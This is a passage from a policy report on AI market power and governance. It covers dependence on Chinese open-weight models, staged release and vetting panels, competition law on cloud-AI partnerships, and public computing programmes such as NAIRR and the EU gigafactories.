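The chairmen compare this with the spread of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American phone companies bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models may be harder to trace than phone equipment because companies can rename them and build them into other products. The House Homeland Security Committee also argues that China is deliberately creating dependence. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

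The comparison is only partly convincing. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid Chinese developers or maintained commercial agreements with them. Alibaba can't switch off a copy that runs on someone else's server, so these companies depend on Alibaba mainly for the next version. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, Airbnb could keep using its current one for the months it took to switch to another. A hidden flaw would be more serious, since it would already be in every copy and ordinary tests might miss it.

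Competition among open models is also narrower than it looks. Four Chinese companies made eight of the 12 open models that Reflection compared with Beam.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the chairmen's 12 recommendations, which include an American open-weight initiative, a list of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The component list would be useful wherever a model came from, because a company can't replace something it doesn't know it has. American open models would give customers more choice. The *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) raises concern about companies having to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, and a ban without a good alternative would leave them with only the expensive ones.

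### Releasing models in stages

Tse and colleagues propose sorting AI models into three risk zones. Developers would release green models freely, release yellow ones in stages or only to approved users, and hold red ones back. The zone depends partly on how well society could cope with misuse, so a yellow model could turn green as defences improve. But if developers wrongly rate a model green and publish its weights, nobody can recall them. The framework leaves most of these judgements to developers, including Z.ai, which co-wrote it.

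Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Vetted security partners tested it first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable security models. Two weeks is very little time to repair software. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives those companies 90 days before it publishes the details.

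Thinking Machines suggests hosted fine-tuning as an intermediate stage. Customers adapt a model with their own data while the weights stay on the company's servers, so the company can monitor use and close accounts. This keeps many of the benefits of openness, but it also preserves the company's power to cut customers off. Thinking Machines hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage.

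*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that openness depend on demonstrated safety. The think tank CFG suggests that some weights might in future go only to verified users for approved purposes. This restriction is fragile if there are many users, because any one of them could leak the weights. If 200 organisations each had a 1% chance per year of leaking their copy, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 87%. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone posted them on a public forum about a week later.

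For specialised biological models, guarding the most sensitive data may work better than guarding the weights, because a university can afford to train many of these models. Most biological data could stay open. Approved researchers could train models on the sensitive data inside a secure platform, much as they already analyse UK Biobank's health records without downloading them.

### Who should decide who qualifies?

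AI companies know their restricted models best, but they have commercial reasons to favour some applicants for access. A biologist at a competing drug developer might doubt that Anthropic, which has its own drug programmes, would judge an application fairly. Governments are better at checking identities and criminal records, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a reason not to give officials the whole decision.

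Splitting the job would reduce both problems. In the United States, health or agriculture officials register laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, and the FBI checks the people who work with those pathogens. For AI, a government agency could run the security checks, and an independent panel could judge whether applicants had a legitimate need and adequate safeguards. The company would then only carry out the decision.

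Even an accurate panel would make many mistakes. Suppose 100,000 people apply, ten of whom are malicious, and the panel catches 90% of the malicious applicants while wrongly rejecting 2% of the honest ones. It would turn away nine malicious people and about 2,000 honest ones, so applicants would need a quick appeal to someone outside the panel. One malicious applicant would still get in, so the company would also have to monitor how people used the model.

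Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies eight principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom drew from long-lasting fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Several are useful tests for a vetting body:

- clear rules about who qualifies;
- a say in those rules for the people they affect;
- monitors who answer to the users;
- penalties that match the offence;
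- cheap, fast ways to settle disputes.

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave outside applicants no say in the rules and no independent appeal. But Ostrom's principles need some adjustment for dangerous models, because a misused model mostly harms people who never asked to use it, whereas fishers who ruin a fishery harm themselves. The panel should therefore include not only scientists and security researchers but also people who represent the public.

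Garrido-Merchán describes data trusts for patient records, in which a trustee controls the pooled records and has a legal duty to the patients. The trustee could decide which AI developers may use the records and on what terms.

The panel's funding also matters, because if AI companies could choose and pay their own vetting body, the most lenient one would attract the most business. Credit-rating agencies faced this pressure before the 2008 financial crisis and gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. A compulsory levy on frontier developers would avoid the problem.

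The panel would also have to work quickly. If open models catch up in six months, an approval that takes three months is useful for only the remaining three.

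## What can competition law do?

Governments can use competition law to limit the power of a company that owns a powerful AI model, whereas a vetting panel that decides who may use the model leaves that power unchanged. They can block some acquisitions and ban some ways of treating rivals and customers, but they can't act against a company simply for being large. Under the traditional rules, they must show that a deal or practice harms competition, and many ties between cloud companies and AI developers don't fit those tests well.

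### Three routes

To block a merger, a US agency must show that the merger's effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The EU can block a deal that would significantly impede effective competition. The harm is easiest to see when two rivals merge, but a deal can also harm competition when one company supplies the other's competitors.

To punish abuse of dominance, an authority first has to prove that a company is dominant, which EU courts normally presume at a market share of 50%. It then has to prove that the company used its position to exclude rivals, for example by selling below cost or refusing to supply something they can't do without. Such cases are slow. The European Commission began investigating Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010, and the EU's highest court settled the matter only in 2024.

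The third route is to set rules in advance for designated companies. The regulator has to show that a company is large, entrenched and hard for others to avoid, but not that it has harmed anyone. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 and a British law of 2024 work like this. The United States has no federal equivalent.

Three common arrangements in AI can escape all of these.

| Arrangement | Merger control | Abuse of dominance | Rules in advance |
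|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | EU review requires a change of control | Buying shares isn't an abuse in itself | The DMA makes companies report takeovers, not small stakes |
| Cloud credits | Nobody buys a company | The provider must be dominant and the discount must exclude rivals | The DMA has no duty aimed at them |
| Hiring a start-up's staff | Counts only if the staff and technology amount to a business | Recruiting is normally lawful | The DMA has no duty aimed at it |

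British law reaches further, because the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives only "material influence" over a company. Even so, it let all of these go ahead:

- Amazon and Anthropic (September 2024): the companies' British business was too small for a review.
- Google and Anthropic (November 2024): the CMA decided that Google had not gained material influence.
- Microsoft and OpenAI (March 2025): Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 but had not moved on to control, so there was no new merger to review.
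- Microsoft and Inflection (September 2024): Microsoft had hired most of the start-up's staff and licensed its models. The CMA treated this as a merger but cleared it, because Inflection was too weak a competitor.

Cloud credits, which give start-ups free or discounted computing, are hard to condemn because the start-ups want them. In its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the CMA accepted that smaller providers might be unable to match the credits from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It did not find that credits were harming competition at the time, but thought they could if they became larger.

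### The American study of partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic, and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic.

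The developers had to spend a large part of this money on their investor's own cloud. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion, and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on computing that costs the investor $1.5 billion to provide. The investor gets $4 billion worth of shares for a net outlay of $2.5 billion, while an investor without a cloud would have to pay the full $4 billion.

FTC staff listed three possible harms. A cloud company might keep chips from its partner's rivals, the contracts might make it harder for the developer to leave, and the cloud company might learn confidential details that help it build competing models. The staff called these "areas to watch" and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. The study appeared three days before the change of administration, and the FTC has apparently not challenged any of the three partnerships since.

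The second concern has weakened, because OpenAI and Anthropic now rent from several providers. The third remains, because all three cloud companies develop their own models.

### Cloud rules in the EU and Britain

On December 8, 2026, the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the first cloud services to come under the law. The law normally applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. According to Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, no cloud service had qualified before because cloud companies mostly sell to other companies, whose individual users are hard to count.

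The Commission therefore opened special investigations in November 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). In June 2026 it gave its preliminary view that Amazon and Microsoft had led the cloud market for nearly two decades and that their proprietary technology made it hard for customers to leave.

Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply. They must let customers move data out continuously and in real time, and must not restrict switching between software services on their clouds. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, which for Amazon would be more than $70 billion at its 2025 revenue. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google.

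Microsoft has a point if the aim is to loosen control of AI compute, because Google owns more of it than anyone else despite having only 14% of the world's cloud market. The DMA also does little for an AI developer that can't get chips, because its duty to offer fair and non-discriminatory terms covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not clouds. A third investigation, into whether the law suits cloud services, is still open.

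The CMA had reached similar conclusions about the market in July 2025. In Britain and the European Economic Area, Microsoft and AWS each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure, and Google had 5–10%. These shares imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least

30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825

which is just above the American threshold for high concentration. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. At that rate, about 90% would still be with the same provider after ten years. The two leaders had also earned returns well above their cost of capital for a number of years. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% too high, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year.

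The inquiry recommended that the CMA's board consider designating AWS and Microsoft under the new British law. In March 2026 the board instead accepted commitments that Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* describes as non-binding. By October both companies had dropped their fees for customers moving data to another provider and connected their data centres directly to Google's (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). The CMA still wants both companies to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move whole systems from one cloud to another. In November it asked for evidence on these problems (CMA, 2026, *Business software and cloud services*).

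Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, a law firm's commentary, praises the deal as pragmatic. The deal brought results within about six months, while the EU's rules will take effect about a year and a half after the EU began its investigation. But the companies could go back on their promises, which they made under a real threat of formal investigation. Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that the CMA has kept open the option of a formal investigation.

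Microsoft faces a separate British case over business software. The inquiry found that Microsoft sometimes charged Amazon and Google more than its own cloud customers for the same software. The CMA has proposed designating Microsoft in this market and must decide by February 13, 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

These measures should help an ordinary business move its files and applications, but they matter much less to a frontier lab looking for 100,000 chips. The CMA found in 2025 that renting out AI chips had little effect on competition in the rest of the cloud market, because the chips can't replace ordinary cloud services and only a few customers, mostly model developers, rented them.

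### Illumina and Grail

Illumina's purchase of Grail is an example from biotechnology of a supplier buying one of its customers. Illumina makes most of the world's DNA sequencing machines. Grail, which began as an Illumina spin-out in 2015, uses them to test a single blood sample for signs of many cancers. In September 2020, Illumina agreed to buy Grail for about $8 billion. At the time, other companies were developing similar tests on Illumina's machines.

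The European Commission's *Mergers* explains how Illumina's purchase of Grail could harm competition. Grail's rivals depended on Illumina's technology, and after the purchase Illumina would be both able and motivated to withhold it. Raising prices or slowing technical support could have the same effect as an outright refusal to supply them.

Whether this would pay depends on how many of the rivals' customers would go to Grail. Let *s* be Illumina's profit from the sequencing in each test, *g* Grail's own profit per test and *α* the fraction of Grail that Illumina owns. Cutting off a rival costs Illumina *s* for every lost test. It gains *s* + *αg* for each of those customers who buys from Grail instead, so the strategy pays if the fraction who do so is greater than

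s / (s + αg)

Suppose *s* is $100 and *g* is $300. If Illumina owns all of Grail, cutting off Grail's rivals is profitable when more than 25% of their customers switch to Grail. If Illumina owns only about 14.5% of Grail's shares, as it did before the purchase, that threshold rises to about 70%. A minority stake therefore gives a supplier some reason to favour the company it has invested in, but a much weaker one than full ownership does.

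Illumina offered Grail's rivals long-term contracts with the same prices and service as Grail would get. The Commission thought these offers insufficient and prohibited Illumina's purchase of Grail on September 6, 2022. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The European Commission prohibits and plans to unwind Illumina's acquisition of Grail* notes that the decision rested on harm to innovation, which was unusual for a deal between a supplier and its customer. Such harm is difficult to prove because it concerns products that companies might have developed.

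By then Illumina had owned Grail for a year. It completed the purchase in August 2021 without waiting for approval, according to Fierce Biotech's *European Union blocks Illumina’s years-long quest for Grail*. The Commission later ordered it to undo the deal, and the FTC did the same in April 2023. An American appeals court found substantial evidence for the FTC's theory but told the agency to reconsider how it had treated Illumina's offer to rivals. Illumina gave up and spun Grail off in June 2024, keeping 14.5% of the shares, according to *Illumina wins Grail battle* (2024).

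Ten weeks later, Illumina won its case in Europe. Grail had no revenue when the companies announced the deal, so the purchase fell below the review thresholds of the EU and all its member states. The Commission had invited national authorities to refer it anyway, and France and five other countries did. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024) explains that, under the judgment of September 3, national authorities can't refer a deal they have no power to examine themselves, because companies must be able to tell in advance who may review their plans. The Commission withdrew its decisions three days later, according to IEU Monitoring (2024), but Grail was already independent.

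The court ruled only on jurisdiction, so it did not reject the theory of harm. Within weeks, the judgment led several countries to withdraw their requests for the Commission to review Microsoft's hiring of staff from the AI company Inflection.

Thresholds based on revenue can miss the young companies that matter most in AI and biotechnology. Germany and Austria also use the price of the deal, which would be a better guide to Grail's importance than its sales. Other countries, including Italy, can call in smaller deals for review. Italy's referral allowed the Commission to examine Nvidia's purchase of the software start-up Run:ai, which it cleared in December 2024.

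### Separating clouds from models

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, proposes that governments go beyond ordinary competition law and use tools developed for railways, banks and telephone networks, alongside publicly owned alternatives.

The strictest of these is structural separation, which stops the owner of infrastructure from competing with customers who depend on it. In 1906 Congress barred American railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railway that owned a coal mine could deny wagons to rival mines. Under a similar rule, Google would have to choose between renting out AI chips and developing Gemini. If it kept the chip rental business, it would have no lab of its own to favour over customers such as Anthropic when chips were scarce.

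Economies of scale are a weak objection to separation. The CMA found that larger cloud companies have lower average costs, but separating Google's cloud from DeepMind wouldn't make any data centre smaller. The loss of coordination is a better objection. DeepMind and Google's engineers can design models and chips to work together, and two separate companies may each add a profit margin. If demand for an AI service is 100 minus its price in dollars, and the computing costs $20 a unit, an integrated monopolist would charge $60. If one monopolist sold the computing to another, which sold the service, the price would be $80. Real cloud companies have competitors, so the increase would be smaller.

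A strict rule could also leave developers with fewer suppliers. SpaceX, for example, might keep its own lab and stop renting data centres to Anthropic.

If separation covered minority stakes too, it would remove an important source of funding for developers. In November 2024 the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, in the case about its search monopoly. Anthropic objected that this would damage its business, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025. The objection is weaker now that Anthropic has raised $93.5 billion on the stock market, but a new developer might still need a cloud company's money.

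### Equal terms and interoperability

A milder rule would let cloud companies keep their labs but make them serve rivals on equal terms. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues for non-discriminatory access to data, compute and models, so that a few companies can't decide who gets to build applications.

The difficulty is enforcement, as it was with Illumina's offer to Grail's rivals. A regulator can compare prices fairly easily, but it would struggle to tell whether a cloud company gave its own lab better engineers or earlier access to new chips. It would also need a rule for shortages. Suppose customers order 150,000 chips when only 100,000 are available, and everyone gets the same fraction of their order. A lab that orders 60,000 receives 40,000. If it doubles its order while the others don't, it receives about 57,000, so every customer has a reason to exaggerate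 its needs. Non-refundable deposits would discourage this, but would favour richer labs.

The rule would probably do more good if it also covered Nvidia, whose market position is much stronger than any cloud company's. Small cloud companies could then ask for the same delivery times as large ones, and Nvidia could still give discounts that reflected real savings on large orders.

Interoperability requires less supervision. Common formats for data, logins and software make switching easier, and a regulator can test whether a transfer works. Brookings reports that closed models take about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue even though open ones are often cheaper, and attributes this partly to applications that depend on one developer's interface. Some customers may prefer closed models because they are better. Interoperability would help the others switch, but it wouldn't increase the supply of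 chips.

### Would utility regulation work?

Governments often regulate the prices that electricity and water companies charge because building a second network would be wasteful. Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some AI applications have similar economics. If training a model costs $10 billion, and answering each of ten billion requests costs $1, a single company that answers them all has an average cost of $2 per request. If five companies each train their own model and divide the requests equally, the average cost is $6 per request.

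But a single company wouldn't necessarily charge $2 or keep improving its model. Several frontier labs have survived, and open-weight developers are only months behind them, so the market doesn't yet look like a natural monopoly. ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines looks more like one, but an American regulator couldn't directly set a Dutch company's prices.

Utility regulators usually set prices to cover a company's running costs and depreciation, plus a fair return on its capital. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that if the allowed return is higher than the cost of capital, the company has a reason to invest too much. Applying this formula to compute could reward hyperscalers for buying even more chips. The regulator would also have to estimate depreciation for equipment that may be out of date in a few years. For now, a duty to serve customers without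 discrimination seems more useful than price control.

### Does competition make AI less safe?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models an AI race in which each team can give up some safety to go faster, and the fastest team wins everything. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. If real AI races work the same way, a competition authority that helps new labs reach the frontier could make everyone less safe.

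The objection applies to some remedies more than others. Equal access to chips could increase the number of frontier labs, but easier switching between ordinary clouds would hardly affect it. Separation might even slow the race by cutting some labs off from the profits of search and online shopping. The model is also based on a winner-takes-all race, whereas today's leading AI developers share the market.

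Competition can improve safety when customers can tell which models are safer. A bank, for example, has good reason to avoid a model that leaks its records. Competition works badly for risks that fall mainly on people other than the customer, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Safety rules that bind every developer would reduce those risks more reliably than leaving the market concentrated.

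### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Companies may want to cooperate on safety without waiting for a law. American and European law both ban agreements between competitors that restrict competition, and a good motive isn't always a defence. An engineers' society barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap work could be dangerous. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the law doesn't allow companies to argue that competition itself is harmful.

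Whether competition law allows rivals to cooperate depends on what they agree to do. In 1999 the European Commission let washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least energy-efficient models. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over an agreement with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust fumes better than the law required. By analogy, AI developers could probably agree on a minimum safety test if each remained free to do more, but probably could not agree to limit their safety efforts.

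Developers can probably also share information about dangerous flaws and testing methods without an exemption, if they don't discuss prices, customers or release plans. Clear guidance from competition authorities would help, because cautious lawyers may advise against even harmless meetings. A joint promise to delay a model or stop a training run is much riskier, since a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict supply. If Anthropic and its rivals wanted to slow AI development together, they might need legal protection.

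The simplest solution is a law that requires the delay, as Dario Amodei has proposed, because then the companies wouldn't need an agreement. Informal encouragement from officials doesn't give AI companies immunity, even if they sign an accord at the White House. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that officials' knowledge and approval did not excuse oil companies that had worked together to raise prices. The Defense Production Act does allow the president to arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, with some protection from competition law, but that would leave the decision largely to one administration.

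A narrow exemption would be safer. An independent authority could approve each agreement in advance, publish its terms and let any developer join. The agreement should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless the companies show they need more time for specific safety work. Without such limits, the largest developers could use a pause to protect their lead, a form of regulatory capture. The authority should also hear from smaller developers and customers before approving a pause, since they would bear much of the harm.

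## What can public infrastructure and shared ownership do?

Competition law can change how a cloud company treats its customers, but it doesn't create another supplier or give the public a share of the profits. Proposals for public infrastructure and shared ownership have three separate aims:

- independent research, so that scientists can study or use AI without relying on a company with an interest in the results;
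- a public option, so that users have somewhere to go if a company raises its prices or cuts them off;
- a share of the returns for people who don't own AI companies.

A scheme can achieve one of these without advancing the others. For example, a university supercomputer pays no dividends, and biologists don't get computing time from a fund that holds AI shares.

### Public computers in late 2026

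The main American programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), lets researchers apply for time on computers that federal agencies, universities and companies already run. It began as a pilot in January 2024, with some of the capacity donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. UC San Diego's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF) has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which will help turn the pilot into a permanent service with a single portal. That money pays for coordination, training and support rather than chips. In 2023 a government task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on the resource over six years.

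*Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, 2026) describes a related $24.5 million platform that lets universities share data without moving large files. The NSF is also starting regional computing hubs, ten at first, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). But the National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* reports that the number of researchers who rely on such facilities and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment.

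The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the EU runs with participating countries, has deployed 12 supercomputers. JUPITER in Germany, one of the largest, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The undertaking also oversees 19 "AI factories", centres that give free support to start-ups and small companies, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

Britain's largest AI research computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The government plans to expand public AI computing capacity about twentyfold by 2030.

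| Programme | Chips | Who allocates time | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Mostly Nvidia | NSF and its partners, after reviewing proposals | Researchers and educators at American institutions, some small firms with federal grants |
| EU supercomputers and AI factories | Mostly Nvidia and AMD | EuroHPC and the host centres, through regular calls | Researchers, public bodies and companies in participating countries |
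| UK research computers | Nvidia, Intel and AMD | Government research funders, through calls | British academics and small companies |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | Probably American | Public buyers for their share, the operator for the rest | Anyone, including hyperscalers |

### Europe's gigafactories

On July 30, 2026, the EU opened bidding for up to seven AI gigafactories, data centres several times larger than its existing AI factories. DW reports that the EU and its member states are supposed to provide €10 billion and private investors €20 billion. Only about €1 billion of the EU's own money is certain so far, and the participating states must at least match it. Another €4 billion from the EU depends on its budget after 2027. The €1 billion that is certain and an equal sum from the states would cover about three weeks of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third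 quarter of 2026.

The public won't own the EU's AI gigafactories. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that private consortiums will pay for them up front, while the EU and member states promise to buy computing time once they open. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. France has already promised to order €100 million of capacity for its public administration, including research and hospitals, according to Agence Europe.

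This arrangement limits the risk to taxpayers, who pay only for a site that works. But most of the capacity can still be sold to anyone. The tender allows hyperscalers to be the first large customers, and the services they run there may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. A gigafactory could therefore open with Microsoft as its main tenant, which would do little to give Europeans an alternative. The tender does require bidders that start with a few large customers to have a plan to find others over time.

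The chips won't reduce Europe's dependence much either. Consortiums may buy them from Europe or like-minded countries, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*.

Bidding for Europe's AI gigafactories started slowly. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had extended the deadline from November 12 to December 3 after receiving no offers, although bidders for large contracts often wait until the last few days. The deadline for the four smaller sites has since been moved to February 2027 so that member states can finish approving their budgets (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Industry has shown some interest,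 with Nokia and Telia among the members of one consortium (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026).

### How does this compare with OpenAI?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. By Nvidia's published speeds, each chip in JUPITER or Isambard-AI is about as fast as an H100, each Blackwell chip is 2.3 times as fast, and each newer Rubin chip is almost 9 times as fast.

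Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the planned size as at least 75,000 chips at each of four sites and at least 100,000 at each of three, or at least 600,000 in all. Haeck's *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a smaller first phase of 25,000 chips at each of four sites and 40,000 at each of three, or 220,000 in all.

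| Public capacity | Chips | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| Horizon, a new NSF machine in Texas | about 4,000 | 9,000 | 0.5% |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| Gigafactories, first phase, Blackwell | 220,000 | 510,000 | 29% |
| Gigafactories, complete, Blackwell | 600,000 | 1.4 million | 79% |
| Gigafactories, complete, Rubin | 600,000 | 5.3 million | about 300% |

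The last two rows differ so much because the tender counts chips rather than computing power. Sites that open in 2028 would presumably use Rubin chips or something newer, so the last row is more realistic for the finished project.

However, public users would get only part of this capacity. If the EU bought the maximum and member states matched it exactly, together they would pay for 34% of the computing equipment. With Rubin chips, a proportional share of the computing time would equal about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly what OpenAI had in 2025.

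The first gigafactories should open around the end of 2028. By then, OpenAI would have 14 million H100-equivalents even if its compute only doubled each year, which is half its recent growth rate. The public share of the gigafactories' first phase would be less than 5% of that. The gigafactories could greatly increase the computing power available to European researchers, but they will still have far less than a frontier lab.

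### Which research fits?

Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024, took about 31 million hours on H100s. The time a machine would need for the same job is roughly

days = chip-hours / (24 × number of H100-equivalents)

Isambard-AI would need about 237 days and JUPITER 54, if each machine did nothing else. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could in principle have done the same computing in 18 hours. A model that needed ten times as much computing would occupy all of JUPITER for a year and a half.

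Most research needs far less computing power than training a large model. With 64 H100 chips for a week, a group could adapt a medium-sized open-weight model, look for signs of deception in its internal activity or run a large set of safety tests. Isambard-AI could support about 4,400 projects of that size a year, or one and a half training runs the size of Llama's. Biology research is especially well suited to this scale. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in about eleven days on 128 cores of an early version of its TPU chip, and a protein-design experiment like Anthropic's would also fit easily within such a project.

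Public machines are too small to train a frontier model from scratch, or to repeat large training runs enough times to show whether a safety method still works as models grow. Independent answers to questions like this would be among the most useful. More chips also wouldn't let outside researchers inspect Claude or GPT, because the companies keep the weights. Researchers need a right of access, which a government could grant without buying any chips.

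NAIRR and the British and European machines are worth having for independent research, and more money would probably be best spent on many medium-sized grants of computing time. Relying less on capacity from the companies whose models researchers test would also help. These steps would narrow the university compute gap but not close it.

### Public AI for ordinary users

Serving users takes less computing than one might expect. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving roughly a billion people, which works out at about 1,150 users per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the JUPITER supercomputer could serve about 28 million people, but only if it stopped all its scientific work.

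A public service would also need a model. In 2022 a large scientific collaboration used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. In 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters and openly documented training data. Neither was close to the best commercial models. A government could instead run someone else's open-weight model. This would be cheaper and the model would usually be better, but the government would have to wait for the developer to release each new version.

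Reliability is a harder problem. Research computers run jobs in a queue, and a user's allocation normally ends after some months. A chemist in a small European biotechnology firm could use one to rank ten thousand molecules, but a hospital that needed answers every minute could not depend on it. The gigafactories are better suited to continuous service, so the conditions that governments attach to their purchases matter. A government could, for instance, reserve some capacity for customers whose supplier had suddenly withdrawn. Emerson's theory of dependence suggests that such a reserve would weaken a supplier's power even if few customers ever used it.

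### The Protein Data Bank

Shared data has a better record than shared computing. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, an archive that began in 1971 with seven. A laboratory might spend months or years working out one structure. The archive now has about 250,000, and replacing them would cost about $25 billion, at a common estimate of $100,000 each. No company would have started such a collection in 1971 to train an AI model half a century later.

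Four rules did most of the work:

- Scientists must deposit a structure before a journal publishes their paper about it.
- Everyone uses a common format, and staff check each entry for errors.
- Anyone may use the data for any purpose without paying.
- Public funders in several countries share the cost, and centres on different continents keep copies.

The first rule came only around 1990, when journals and funders began to insist on deposits. Deposits had been voluntary for almost two decades, and many scientists kept their data private while using everyone else's. Journals can easily refuse to publish a paper, and scientists need publications, so nearly all scientists complied. Companies don't need publications in the same way, which helps explain why drugmakers still have large private collections of structures.

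DeepMind had no legal obligation to the archive. It gave AlphaFold 2 and its predictions away, but Isomorphic has since kept its best system secret. One view is that this is fine because copying data doesn't use it up, charging would deter small users, and the public gains from better drugs and from taxes on the profits. The objection is that upkeep still costs money, and that the private systems that benefit most may add nothing to the archive.

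Garrido-Merchán describes this as free-riding and discusses licences that require users to give something back. Such a licence can't apply to structures the archive has already released without conditions, and it would be hard to prove which data had influenced a particular model. A fee would be simpler but wouldn't achieve much, because the archive's running costs are tiny compared with a drugmaker's budget and the archive mainly needs more data.

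Regulators could require drugmakers to deposit the structures behind a drug when it wins approval, just as journals required academics to deposit theirs. By then patents normally protect the drug, so the company would lose little. Structures from failed projects would be even more useful for training models, but this rule would miss them because companies don't seek approval for failed drugs. Governments could ask for those structures after, say, five years, in return for research tax credits.

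UK Biobank already requires researchers who use its data, including those at companies, to return their results so that others can use them. They must also propose health research in the public interest, pay a fee that has typically been a few thousand pounds for three years, and promise not to identify participants. Companies keep their inventions, but UK Biobank reserves the right to object if they use patents to unreasonably restrict health research or care. These terms suit medical records, which need controlled access anyway, but applying them to protein structures would slow down thousands of harmless projects.

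### Governing AI as a commons

In June 2026 Garrido-Merchán proposed classifying shared AI resources on a grid of five layers (data, compute, models, knowledge and energy) and Elinor Ostrom's eight principles, and placed ten kinds of institution in it. A commons in this sense is a resource whose users make the rules. NAIRR and EuroHPC don't meet that definition, since officials decide who is eligible and who gets computing time. NAIRR's new operations centre will have a forum where users can give feedback but not vote.

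Ownership matters most in a data cooperative, where members pool their data, vote on how it is used and share what users pay for it. A patient group, for example, could license its members' records to a drug developer. Contracts govern outside users. The main sanction against a member is expulsion, which is too harsh for minor offences and too weak if the member has already copied the data. Garrido-Merchán finds that graduated penalties are among the least developed features of shared AI institutions generally.

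His main claim is that sharing only one layer doesn't last, because a company can restrict access to the results at another. AlphaFold 3 fits this well, since DeepMind trained a restricted model largely on open data. But the Protein Data Bank has lasted for more than fifty years while sharing mainly data. The claim also rests on his own ratings of institutions, not on a count of which ones survived. Newer models have long since overtaken BLOOM, one of his examples of a commons that spans several layers.

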